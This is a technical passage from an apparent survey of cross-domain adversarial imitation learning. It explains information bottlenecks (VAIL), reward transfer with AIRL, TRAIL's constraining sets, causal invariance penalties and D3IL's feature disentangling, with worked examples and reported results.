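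As in DisentanGAIL, the encoder F turns each observation into a Gaussian distribution over z. Mutual information compares this distribution with p(z), the distribution of the features over all observations:

$$I(o;z)=\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(z|o)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big].$$

Computing p(z) would mean averaging the encoder's output over every possible image. Peng and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The replacement raises the result by exactly the divergence between the two distributions:

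$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(z|o)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]=I(o;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\ \ge\ I(o;z).$$

The left side is therefore an upper bound, and a simple formula gives its value for each image. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{F,\,D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(D(z),c)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(z|o)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]\le I_c,$$

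where I_c is the information budget and the second average covers equal numbers of expert and learner observations. A multiplier β turns the constraint into a penalty. After each gradient step on the encoder and discriminator, the algorithm updates β by the same rule that DisentanGAIL uses for prior data: β rises in proportion to the excess when the average divergence is above I_c, and falls when it is below.

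For one Gaussian feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost in nats is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

Suppose the feature records only the camera, with a positive mean for the first and a negative mean for the second.

| Means | Standard deviation | Cost (nats) | Error when guessing the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.05 and −0.05 | 1 | 0.001 | 48% |
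| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| +0.795 and −0.795 | 0.607 | 0.50 | 9.5% |
| +1 and −1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | almost 0 |

A feature with no noise would have an infinite penalty. The third row also shows that the bound can be loose. That feature contains 0.34 nats of information about the observation, and the remaining 0.16 nats of its penalty come from the mismatch between p(z) and r(z).

### An upper bound and what it guarantees

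If an encoder lowers an upper bound on mutual information to 0.5 nats, its features contain at most 0.5 nats of information about the observation. TPIL and DisentanGAIL use lower bounds, so the true mutual information can be higher than the value they estimate. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) explains that the upper bound requires the density of z given the observation, which is available here because the encoder defines it. Most lower bounds need only samples. The paper also notes that MINE's estimates from finite batches are strictly neither upper nor lower bounds.

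The guarantee extends to the domain, since the features can't contain more information about the camera than about the whole image:

$$I(z;d)\le I(o;z)\le I_c.$$

But the guarantee is weak at useful budgets. Peng and colleagues use 0.5 nats in most of their imitation experiments, which allows up to 0.72 bits of information about the domain. Guaranteeing DisentanGAIL's limit of 0.001 bits this way would leave the features with almost no information about anything, including task progress. A direct upper bound on I(z; d) would avoid this. *CLUB* (2020) derives one from samples when one variable's distribution given the other is known. When that distribution is unknown, it learns an approximation, and the guarantee depends on how good the approximation is.

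Peng and colleagues recommend an information budget below 1, reasoning that telling two classes apart perfectly takes 1 bit. Their formula measures information in nats, so the threshold should be 0.693 nats, but the budgets in their imitation and reward-learning experiments are below both figures.

### The camera is the cheapest feature

A general bottleneck limits how much information the encoder can keep, and which features it keeps depends on how much each one helps to predict the expert label per nat of information. In the earlier twelve-frame example, a noiseless goal feature contains 0.98 bits about the frame but only 0.196 bits about the expert label. A camera feature contains 1 bit about the frame, and all of it helps to predict the label because every expert frame comes from the first camera, so the camera feature is five times as useful per bit.

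No feature can contain more information about a label than about the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show in general that when the input determines the label, a noisy copy of the label reaches this limit at every budget up to the label's entropy. One such copy equals the label with some probability and is otherwise a constant. Kolchinsky and colleagues call these solutions uninteresting because they describe nothing in the input beyond the label. If c and d are equal on every frame, a noisy copy of the expert label is also a noisy copy of the camera label, so an optimal feature under any budget can ignore the arm.

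Adding recordings of failures in the source domain fixes TPIL but doesn't change this argument, because a copy of c is still optimal and computing c still requires using the camera to tell the expert's successes from the learner's. Work on task-relevant adversarial imitation raises the same objection to general regularisation.

A tighter budget makes the discriminator less confident without making its reward more informative. With the feature in the table's fourth row, an ideal discriminator outputs about 0.03 at the mean for the second camera, compared with 0.001 in the running example. Peng and colleagues compute the reward from this mean, without the noise. Every frame from the learner still receives the same reward. The bottleneck might avoid this if the camera were harder to detect than the arm's position, but background differences are usually among the easiest things for a network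 to learn.

### Humanoid motion and video

Peng and colleagues call the imitation version of the method variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL). They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, which had to reproduce a skill from a single motion-capture clip. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, over three training runs. After a fall, every remaining step counts as the maximum error of π. Two of the columns include a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply with its input.

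| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | VAIL | VAIL with gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spinkick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by about half or more on every skill except running, which GAIL already did well. On the dance, GAIL's discriminator soon classified almost every sample correctly, while VAIL's settled at about 80% accuracy. Adding fixed noise to the discriminator's last hidden layer helped less (an error of 0.64 on the spinkick, for example), because the network can enlarge its features until the noise no longer matters. The bottleneck penalises this enlargement through its μ² term.

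For imitation from video, Peng and colleagues used a simpler two-dimensional biped and 64-by-64-pixel frames. VAIL learned to run, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences failed. A low fixed β matched GAIL's results, and a high one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Updating β adaptively worked best. Maps of the discriminator's gradients showed that VAIL's reward depended on coherent patches around the character, while GAIL's maps had less structure.

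This is good evidence that the bottleneck helps when the discriminator would otherwise overpower the learner. We can learn little from it about domain differences, because the demonstration was itself a rendering of a simulated reference motion, and Peng and colleagues did not vary the camera or the body. Jiang et al. did have two domains, and they combined the bottleneck with TPIL.

### When an inferred reward can be reused

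Unlike GAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, leaves behind a reward that can train another agent. It builds the policy's own action probability π(a|s) into the discriminator:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

At equilibrium D is one half, as in GAIL, but this now requires e^f to equal π(a|s), so f still encodes which actions the expert prefers.

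On its own, f would transfer badly because it equals the expert's advantage function, which depends on the training environment. This function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. In a maze whose left passage is open, f rewards turning left at the fork, and it would still do so if the passage were later blocked. Splitting f into g and h addresses this, because the terms with h have the form of the reward-shaping terms described at the start and can absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. Only g, which depends on the current state alone, is transferred to the new environment.

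Fu and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics link all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Conversely, a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

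The reward was tested in a maze with a moved wall and on a four-legged "ant" with two disabled legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward from state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

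In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it reached 41% of the true reward's score, and the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. The restriction lowers performance when nothing changes. On the HalfCheetah running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version.

Peng and colleagues added the bottleneck to AIRL, placing noisy encoders before both g and h, and called the result VAIRL. They learned a reward in one maze and used it to train a new policy in the mirror image of that maze. They tested this on a C-maze, which has one internal wall, and an S-maze, which has two. Returns are means and standard deviations over five runs.

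| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 (noise but no limit) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as any method with the bottleneck. On the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty, while VAIRL with the penalty matched the expert. Peng and colleagues credit the information limit because scores fell on both mazes without it. The drop is clear on the C-maze, but on the S-maze it is 11.7 points, about half a standard error, so most of VAIRL's gain there may come from the noisy encoder rather than the limit.

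Later work is mixed on how reliably such rewards transfer. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note several reports of poor transfer with AIRL. They attribute it to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, since their condition on the dynamics holds with high probability for large random environments. But their basic model lets any state follow any other, which a maze does not, although they extend it to cases with some known obstacles.

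*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a harder case, in which actions have so little effect on what happens next that every policy is nearly optimal and even the true reward with its sign reversed explains the experts. The reversed reward then does badly in an environment where actions matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers rewards that may depend on the next state. It proves that if the training data can't show how such a reward is spread over possible next states, the learned reward can take any value wherever the dynamics change.

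More varied demonstrations help a learned reward transfer to new settings. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, learn one reward from two or more versions of a task and use it in a new version. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the dynamics under which the expert should demonstrate next. Their method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested, though their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

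With two cameras, nobody knows those features in advance. In the mazes of Fu and Peng, the agent observes its coordinates, which mean the same thing before and after the walls move. A state-only reward learned from one camera's images lacks this stability, because a new view changes the input to g even when the dynamics stay the same. To be reused, the reward must not depend on the training dynamics and the encoder must not depend on the camera, and AIRL provides only the first.

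### Choosing what to keep from the expert's state

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, use mutual information to decide what to keep. Their method needs only the expert's demonstrations for this step, with no domain labels and no learner recordings. They take genuine pairs of successive states from the demonstrations and make false pairs by drawing two states at random from the same recordings. A label ℓ marks which pairs are genuine. The encoder f for the expert's state should then maximise

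$$I\big((f(s),f(s'));\,\ell\big).$$

A single state carries no information about ℓ, because genuine and false pairs contain the same states. Only the way a quantity changes over time can help tell them apart. A constant background looks the same in both, so it scores zero here, although it is the best possible feature under the general bottleneck. However, the criterion equates relevance with regular change, so a clock running in the background would also score highly. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that the criterion can fail if the expert's transitions are uniformly distributed or if the state is only partly observable.

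In practice they score each number in the state vector separately and keep numbers until additional ones would contribute little. This could miss quantities that are informative only in combination. A second encoder maps the learner's state to the quantities kept from the expert's state. They train this encoder and the policy together against a discriminator that evaluates transitions.

The second encoder could produce expert-like output regardless of what the learner does. To prevent this, the same function encodes both states of a transition. *Learn what matters* gives the example of an expert whose state always decreases and a learner whose state always increases. Separate functions for the two time steps could output a high constant followed by a low one, regardless of the learner's states. A shared linear function can match the expert only by reversing the sign of the learner's states,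 which would be wrong for a task in which direction matters.

In the XMagical benchmark, agents of different shapes push three blocks into a target zone. The criterion kept nine numbers describing the blocks' positions and distances to the zone, and dropped the agent's position. Agents that learned from these numbers came close to the maximum score and beat a version of the XIRL baseline that used the full state. The reward in this comparison was the distance to the expert's average final state, with no discriminator.

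The harder tests involved transferring running between a simulated hopper, walker and half-cheetah. In these tests, the criterion kept mainly the position of the torso. The hopper and walker travelled about 50% as far as they did when trained on their true rewards, and the half-cheetah travelled about 13% as far as the expert. Keeping more of the state generally lowered the scores but made the learner move more like the expert. When the criterion kept three numbers, the hopper and half-cheetah lay down and pushed themselves along the floor, but they lifted their torsos for longer when it kept more. How much of the state to keep therefore depends on whether the expert's gait counts as part of the task.

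All of these experiments use state vectors, even in XMagical, where images were available. Each entry of a state vector always represents the same quantity, such as torso height, so the method can evaluate it separately. A pixel may show the arm in one frame and the background in the next, so selecting pixels would not separate the two. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that handling high-dimensional observations needs further work.

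## Task-relevant adversarial imitation: data that show what to ignore

A discriminator can find irrelevant differences between the expert and the learner even when they share a body and a camera. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a simulated arm that has to lift a red block while a blue and a green one lie nearby. A person demonstrated the task 100 times, with the blocks starting in different places. The extra blocks don't affect success, but a discriminator that memorises their 100 starting positions can recognise every demonstration. It then gives the learner almost no reward, whatever the arm does with the red block.

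Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL) uses recordings in which the task has not yet begun or nobody attempts it. The discriminator must be unable to distinguish the expert's recordings of this kind from the learner's.

### Why irrelevant cues matter more as the learner improves

In the earlier Reacher example, the expert's fingertip is on the dot in 60% of frames and an untrained learner's in 2%. Whether the fingertip is on the dot provides 0.34 bits about the expert label. Once the learner reaches the dot in 50% of frames, it provides only 0.007 bits. A memorised cue that agrees with the expert label in 90% of frames provides 0.53 bits throughout, because practice does not change it. As the learner improves, behaviour therefore becomes less useful to the discriminator, which relies more on the cue.

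Żołna and colleagues use the reward −log(1 − D), where D is again the probability of expert behaviour. If a cue perfectly separates expert frames from learner frames, this reward is close to zero on every learner frame, so it is as flat as in the two-camera example.

### Constraining sets and the reversed loss

TRAIL takes two constraining sets, one from the expert and one from the learner. They can consist of the first frames of each episode, before either arm has done much, or of recordings of random behaviour. The discriminator maximises

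$$\sum_i\big[\log D(o^E_i)+\log(1-D(o^L_i))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbf 1\big[\text{acc}\ge\tfrac12\big]\sum_i\big[\log D(\hat o^E_i)+\log(1-D(\hat o^L_i))\big].$$

The first sum is GAIL's usual objective on expert frames o^E and learner frames o^L. The second is the same objective with its sign reversed, on frames from the constraining sets. It applies only while the discriminator's accuracy on those frames, acc, is at least one half. Żołna and colleagues set λ to 1.

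A toy batch shows the effect. Let p be +1 if the red block is in the air and −1 if it is on the table, and let m be +1 if the other blocks match a memorised demonstration and −1 if they do not. The discriminator computes D = σ(ap + bm), where the weights a and b both start at 0.5.

| Frame | p | m | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch: expert, block lifted | +1 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary batch: learner, block on the table | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
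| Constraining set: expert, first frame | −1 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Constraining set: learner, first frame | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

A D of one half or more counts as "expert", so the discriminator classifies both first frames correctly and the reversed loss applies. The derivatives of the two sums are:

| | For a (lifting) | For b (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | +0.538 | +0.538 |
| Constraining sets | −0.231 | +0.769 |
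| Ordinary minus constraining | +0.769 | −0.231 |

The discriminator ascends this gradient, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises a to 0.577 and lowers b to 0.477. The ordinary batch alone would have raised both equally, because it contains no evidence that lifting matters and the other blocks do not.

After this update, D is 0.475 on the expert's first frame. The discriminator now classifies both first frames as "learner", so accuracy is exactly one half and the reversed loss still applies. Repeating the update on this batch pushes b below zero after 12 updates. In real training, the ordinary batches also contain first frames, which counteracts this push. Turning off the reversed loss when accuracy falls below one half stops the discriminator from learning to label these frames wrongly every time, which would still distinguish the expert's frames from the learner's.

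### Stopping the learner early

Żołna and colleagues also restart the learner's episodes soon after it succeeds, which they call actor early stopping. Without this, a competent learner's recordings fill with successes labelled "non-expert", and the discriminator can only use irrelevant cues to separate them from the expert's successes.

Suppose the block is in the air in 60% of the expert's frames, and the learner lifts it at step 60 of a 200-step episode and holds it there. Success then fills 70% of the learner's frames, and a discriminator that uses only success to tell the two apart outputs 0.46 on successful frames. If the episode instead ends after ten successful steps, success fills only 14% of the learner's frames and the output rises to 0.81. Early stopping deliberately keeps success more common in the expert's recordings than in the learner's.

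The learner has no true reward with which to detect success, so the rule uses the discriminator's score. It restarts an episode once the score has exceeded the episode's running median for ten consecutive steps. With this rule, GAIL reached human performance on lifting, putting a block in a box and stacking. Stopping on the true reward worked even better, while a fixed stopping time worked only if tuned to the task.

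### Lifting a red block beside two others

The experiments used simulated Jaco and Sawyer arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The true reward, used only for evaluation, is 1 for each step in which the task is solved, up to 200 per episode. The discriminator receives images without actions, but the reinforcement learning algorithm also trains on the demonstrations, including their actions, so the learner gets more information than TPIL's does.

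The table shows approximate best rewards in the first 12 hours of training on the Sawyer arm. Augmentation means random changes to the discriminator's images, such as cropping, rotation and shifts in brightness.

| Method | Red block alone | With two other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping, augmentation | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL, augmentation | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL with early stopping, no augmentation | 115 | 5 |
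| TRAIL, no augmentation | 165 | 10 |

With augmentation, adding two irrelevant blocks cut the baseline's reward from 165 to 30 but did not hurt TRAIL. The two methods differ only in the reversed loss, so that loss explains the gap. But TRAIL also failed with the extra blocks when it was used without augmentation, so the reversed loss was not sufficient by itself.

Several tests suggest that the baseline failed because of memorisation. It did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes with the blocks positioned as in the demonstrations. Its discriminator also gave the 100 training demonstrations almost the maximum score, but gave 25 new demonstrations of the same skill only about 0.25. TRAIL's average scores for the two sets were nearly identical.

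They also attached a small classifier to the discriminator's features and trained it to predict which of two random halves a demonstration belonged to. Because the halves were random, the classifier could do this only by recognizing individual demonstrations, not by using information about the task. It did worse on TRAIL's features than on the baseline's.

An oracle discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame simulates perfect use of an irrelevant cue. With the red block alone, agents trained with this discriminator earned about half as much reward as TRAIL, probably because the demonstrations in their training data still had rewards the agents could learn to pursue. With the extra blocks, the agents earned a reward of less than 5.

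In a harder test, the expert's gripper had a different colour from the learner's. This is a true domain difference, as the colour identifies the expert in every frame. GAIL failed to learn, while TRAIL succeeded, though more slowly than before. Constraining sets made of first frames worked as well as sets made of random behaviour, so TRAIL, unlike TPIL and DisentanGAIL, needed no new recordings from the expert's environment.

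### A limit on the output and a limit on the features

TRAIL's constraint resembles DisentanGAIL's limit on prior data, since both require task-free recordings to be indistinguishable, but DisentanGAIL constrains the features while TRAIL constrains the discriminator's output. TRAIL's features can therefore contain the positions of the other blocks, as long as the discriminator does not use them on the constraining sets. Żołna and colleagues note that even with a good method, a new classifier can use the features to identify first frames better than chance, because some of the information that identifies them, such as the red block's position, also matters for the task.

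Because TRAIL constrains the discriminator's output, it needs no second network to estimate what the features reveal, so an encoder cannot meet the constraint by exploiting that network's weaknesses. However, accuracy is a coarse measure. If D is 0.4 on all the expert's first frames and 0.1 on all the learner's, accuracy is one half, but the output still identifies the source of every frame.

Both methods also depend on what the task-free recordings contain. A discriminator could ignore the gripper's colour while the block is on the table and use it once the block is lifted. If no task-free recording shows a lifted block, this rule would satisfy TRAIL's constraint, and an encoder that recorded the colour only for lifted blocks would satisfy DisentanGAIL's limit. However, the gripper experiment suggests that networks do not readily learn such a rule.

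Żołna and colleagues state that gradient reversal did not adequately prevent the discriminator from using irrelevant cues in their setting, but they published no scores for this method. If they applied it only to demonstrations and learner recordings, its failure was predictable, because TPIL also needs recordings of failures from the expert's domain.

### Why general regularisation cannot identify the cue

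Żołna and colleagues argue that a regulariser with no information about the task can't stop a discriminator from using systematic differences between expert and learner. Their baselines support this. Spectral normalisation improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed on the task with extra blocks. A small discriminator on top of a fixed, randomly initialised image network did reasonably well on that task, since random features make memorising harder, but it was clearly worse than TRAIL even with early stopping.

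Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a related result for classification. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, and spurious if its relation to the label can change between environments. Suppose that in the pooled data a digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and its colour in 85%. One explanation is that shape determines the label with some noise, while colour agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in another. Another is that colour determines the label with some noise, while shape agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. Both explanations produce the same pooled data, so no algorithm can choose between them without further information or assumptions.

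They tested this on images in which the spurious feature's relation to the label changed at test time. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) had proposed inferring the environments from the data. That method reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the invariant feature and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which is given each image's environment, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

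In the lifting task, the red block's height and the positions of the other blocks both help to predict the expert label. Limiting information or smoothing the discriminator does not show which of the two to ignore. The constraining sets do show this, because differences between expert and learner before the task begins are unlikely to reflect skill.

### Causal invariance penalties

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, look for the missing information in differences between experts. They add the penalty from invariant risk minimisation to the discriminator's loss. Good features, on this view, are those for which one classifier is optimal in every setting e, where a setting might be one expert's demonstrations. The penalty multiplies the classifier's log-odds by a number w and measures whether changing w from 1 would lower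 the loss L^e in that setting:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L^e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

With the first set of digits, the best single classifier based on colour is 85% confident, so its log-odds are ±1.73. The derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 0.087, in the setting where colour is right 80% of the time, and −0.087 in the other, so each setting adds a penalty of 0.0075λ. A classifier based on shape has no penalty, because shape is right 75% of the time in both settings.

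If the data are pooled before the penalty is computed, the derivative for colour is also zero, and the penalty only discourages badly calibrated confidence, as a general regulariser might. Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the discriminator's data come from different settings, but the example contradicts their argument that nobody has to specify those settings explicitly.

Separate settings would not solve the two-camera problem either. If all experts share a camera that the learner lacks, the camera identifies expert behaviour perfectly in every setting, so it counts as invariant. The same is true of a gripper colour that all experts share or a memorised list of block positions.

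The experimental evidence is mixed. On a navigation task in which each expert visited a different intermediate goal, Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent positive effect, but their penalised versions beat the unpenalised one in only 16 of 32 comparisons. On four simulated locomotion tasks, the penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons and beat a gradient penalty in 15. It raised GAIL's score on the ant from 2,163 to 4,291 with an off-policy learner, which reuses recordings of its earlier behaviour. However, the tasks had no known irrelevant cue to remove, so better general regularisation could explain these gains. None of the experiments used images.

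A follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), keeps the demonstrations separated by expert and trains new policies on the learned rewards after changing the simulator's physics. With altered body masses, the causal penalty raised AIRL's score on the ant from 581 to 1,880. On the hopper, the score rose from 78 to 3,335, but an ordinary smoothness penalty reached 3,383. The causal penalty had no significant effect during adversarial training, unlike in the 2023 experiments. Its best weight depended strongly on the data and environment. Ovinnikov et al. selected the best-performing weights for each task, which requires a true reward to compare them.

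Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, tested the same penalty on policies trained only from recorded demonstrations. Adding it to four existing methods generally did not improve performance and made training less stable. One task was a video game whose picture was rotated 10 degrees left in one training environment and 10 degrees right in the other, then shown upright at test time. Their own method did better, but it needs expert demonstrations from at least two environments. It uses an estimate of mutual information to separate features shared across environments from features specific to each.

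### When constraining sets cannot be built

First frames are suitable only if the task has not visibly begun. TRAIL worked with 1 to 20 of them, but its performance gradually declined with more, presumably because later frames show skill and the reversed loss then penalises the discriminator for recognising it. The same problem arises from the first frame if a demonstration video starts halfway through the task, or if the task is one like balancing a pole, where the first few movements are already part of the skill.

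The irrelevant difference must also be visible in these frames. If a shadow crosses the expert's table only late in each demonstration, the first frames do not show it. Recordings of random behaviour may include such changes, but somebody has to make them in the expert's environment, which is impossible if the demonstrations come from a video found online or a laboratory that no longer exists.

Żołna and colleagues accept that one can construct changing or adversarial conditions in which the sets are hard to choose, but they argue that a set covering only some irrelevant features will always help. This is true only if the sets contain no task-relevant differences. If every demonstration starts with the gripper closer to the block than the learner's episodes do, the reversed loss teaches the discriminator to ignore that distance, which is part of task progress.

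## Adding reconstruction and frame-by-frame alignment

TPIL and DisentanGAIL both rely on the reward discriminator's loss to keep information about task progress in the features. That loss preserves only information that helps to recognise the expert in the recordings collected so far. If the encoder discards something the learner will need later, none of the training losses increases. To guard against this in classifiers, Johansson and colleagues suggested also training the features to reconstruct the input. Two later imitation methods do this while keeping the adversarial training that discourages domain information in the features.

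Choi and colleagues presented the earlier method, D3IL, at NeurIPS 2023. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a successor, DIFF-IL, which aligns single frames as well as sequences. Sungho Choi and Seungyul Han worked on both.

### Separate features for domain and behaviour

D3IL has two encoders for each domain. The behaviour encoder takes four consecutive frames and should keep only information about what the agent does. The domain encoder takes a single frame and should keep only information about what the domain looks like. For the arm with two cameras, the behaviour feature would hold the fingertip's movement relative to the dot, and the domain feature would hold the background colour and viewing angle.

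Two discriminators classify each encoder's output, one predicting the expert label and the other the domain label. As in TPIL, the behaviour encoder is trained to make the expert label easy to predict and the domain label hard to predict. The domain encoder is trained to do the opposite.

D3IL uses Wasserstein critics, which output an unbounded score instead of a probability. A critic learns to give source features high scores and target features low ones, while a penalty keeps the slope of its output close to 1. If the slope is at most 1, the largest possible gap between the two average scores equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the source features must move for their distribution to match the target's.

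The critic avoids a weakness of gradient reversal, which gives the encoder almost no gradient once the domain classifier assigns the correct domain a probability near 1. A critic with a slope of 1 provides a gradient of size 1 however far apart the features are.

Each domain also has a generator, a network that draws four frames from a domain feature and a behaviour feature. Write v(o) for the domain feature of an observation o and b(o) for its behaviour feature. Given one observation from each domain, o_S and o_T, the generators swap the behaviours:

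$$\hat o_S=G_S\big(v(o_S),b(o_T)\big),\qquad \hat o_T=G_T\big(v(o_T),b(o_S)\big).$$

The image ô_S should show the expert's arm doing what the learner's arm did, and ô_T the reverse. Nobody has a real photograph of either, so D3IL checks the swap indirectly, in two ways. Image cycle-consistency swaps the behaviours back and requires the original image to return:

$$G_S\big(v(\hat o_S),b(\hat o_T)\big)\approx o_S.$$

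Feature cycle-consistency requires each feature to survive the swap:

$$b(\hat o_S)\approx b(o_T),\qquad v(\hat o_S)\approx v(o_S).$$

Both checks also apply with the domains exchanged. The generators must also reconstruct each observation from its own two features, and additional critics compare the generated images with real ones.

### What the two checks rule out

Let p be the task progress in a frame, from 0 to 1. Suppose the target behaviour encoder outputs p and the source one outputs p + 10, so the feature always identifies the domain. A target frame with p = 0.3 gives the feature 0.3, from which the source generator draws a source frame with the same progress. The source encoder turns this frame into 10.3. The target generator subtracts 10 from any value above 5 to recover 0.3, and draws the original frame. The image check therefore passes with no error, even though the features contain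 a full bit about the domain. The feature check fails because it compares 0.3 with 10.3.

The feature check is too weak by itself for a different reason. An encoder that outputs the same number for every frame passes it. The expert-label discriminator would rule out a constant, but not a feature that records only whether the behaviour is expert. Reconstructing the image requires much more detail.

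The two checks together still allow one serious error. Suppose that for a frame with progress p, the source encoder outputs p and the target encoder outputs 1 − p. The target encoder then outputs 0.7 for the target frame with p = 0.3, which becomes a source frame with progress 0.7. The source encoder also outputs 0.7 for that frame, and the target generator restores the original. Both checks pass, yet the reward would favour the learner's worst frames. The earlier example of two intervals with opposite labels has the same structure.

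Other parts of D3IL make this error less likely. One loss pulls together the average behaviour features of random motion in the two domains. The image critics compare translated random motion from the target domain with real random motion from the source. Random motion rarely reaches the goal, so a reversed scale would turn mostly low progress into mostly high progress, and the critics could detect it. They couldn't detect the reversal of a feature that is symmetrical under random motion, such as direction when the agent stumbles forwards as often as backwards. Like DisentanGAIL's limit on prior data, this protection relies on random behaviour showing similar progress in both domains.

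Requiring reconstruction also tends to put irrelevant details in the behaviour feature. For the reacher, the domain feature has only 8 numbers, against 9,216 for the behaviour feature, so anything that varies from frame to frame within a domain tends to end up in the behaviour feature. In the block-lifting task that Żołna and colleagues studied, this would include the positions of the irrelevant blocks, which a reward discriminator could then memorise. Choi and colleagues tested D3IL on simple simulated scenes, where almost everything that moves is part of the agent.

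### Drawing the missing expert recordings

Choi and colleagues first train the encoders and generators, then freeze them. D3IL then combines the domain feature of a random recording in the target domain with the behaviour feature of an expert demonstration, and generates images of the learner's body performing the expert's behaviour. This is the recording missing from the table of four kinds.

A new reward discriminator learns to distinguish the features of these drawn expert frames from those of the learner's real frames. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in the GAIL-type reward described at the start. Both kinds of frame now have the target domain's appearance, so the discriminator can no longer identify the expert by the camera, though it could still use blur or other drawing errors. An alternative version replaces the drawn frames' features with the source encoder's features of the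 real demonstrations.

D3IL already has a discriminator for the expert label from training the encoders, but that discriminator learned to separate the expert from random motion. It can therefore classify a learner as an expert when the learner is only slightly better than random. On a balancing task, the new discriminator led to the maximum score of 1,000 in every run, while the old one led to 293 ± 324. On a reacher task, the score was −4.3 with the new discriminator and −11.9 with the old one.

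Freezing the encoders keeps the features fixed while the policy trains, unlike in TPIL and DisentanGAIL. But the only target-domain recordings used to train the encoders show random motion, so the encoders have to extrapolate to good behaviour in that domain. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding the learner's later experience to the training data.

Only the reward depends on images, while the policy receives joint positions and velocities directly. Yang and colleagues criticise TPIL, DisentanGAIL and D3IL for giving the policy this information, since a learner in a realistic setting might have only its camera.

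### Do the older features still separate the domains?

Choi and colleagues trained TPIL and DisentanGAIL to transfer from a two-link reacher to a three-link one and plotted the resulting features with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. If the features contained no domain information, random motion from the two domains should mix, but in TPIL's plot it forms two separate groups. In DisentanGAIL's plot, the learner's random motion lies well apart from the expert's behaviour, although random motion should sometimes resemble it.

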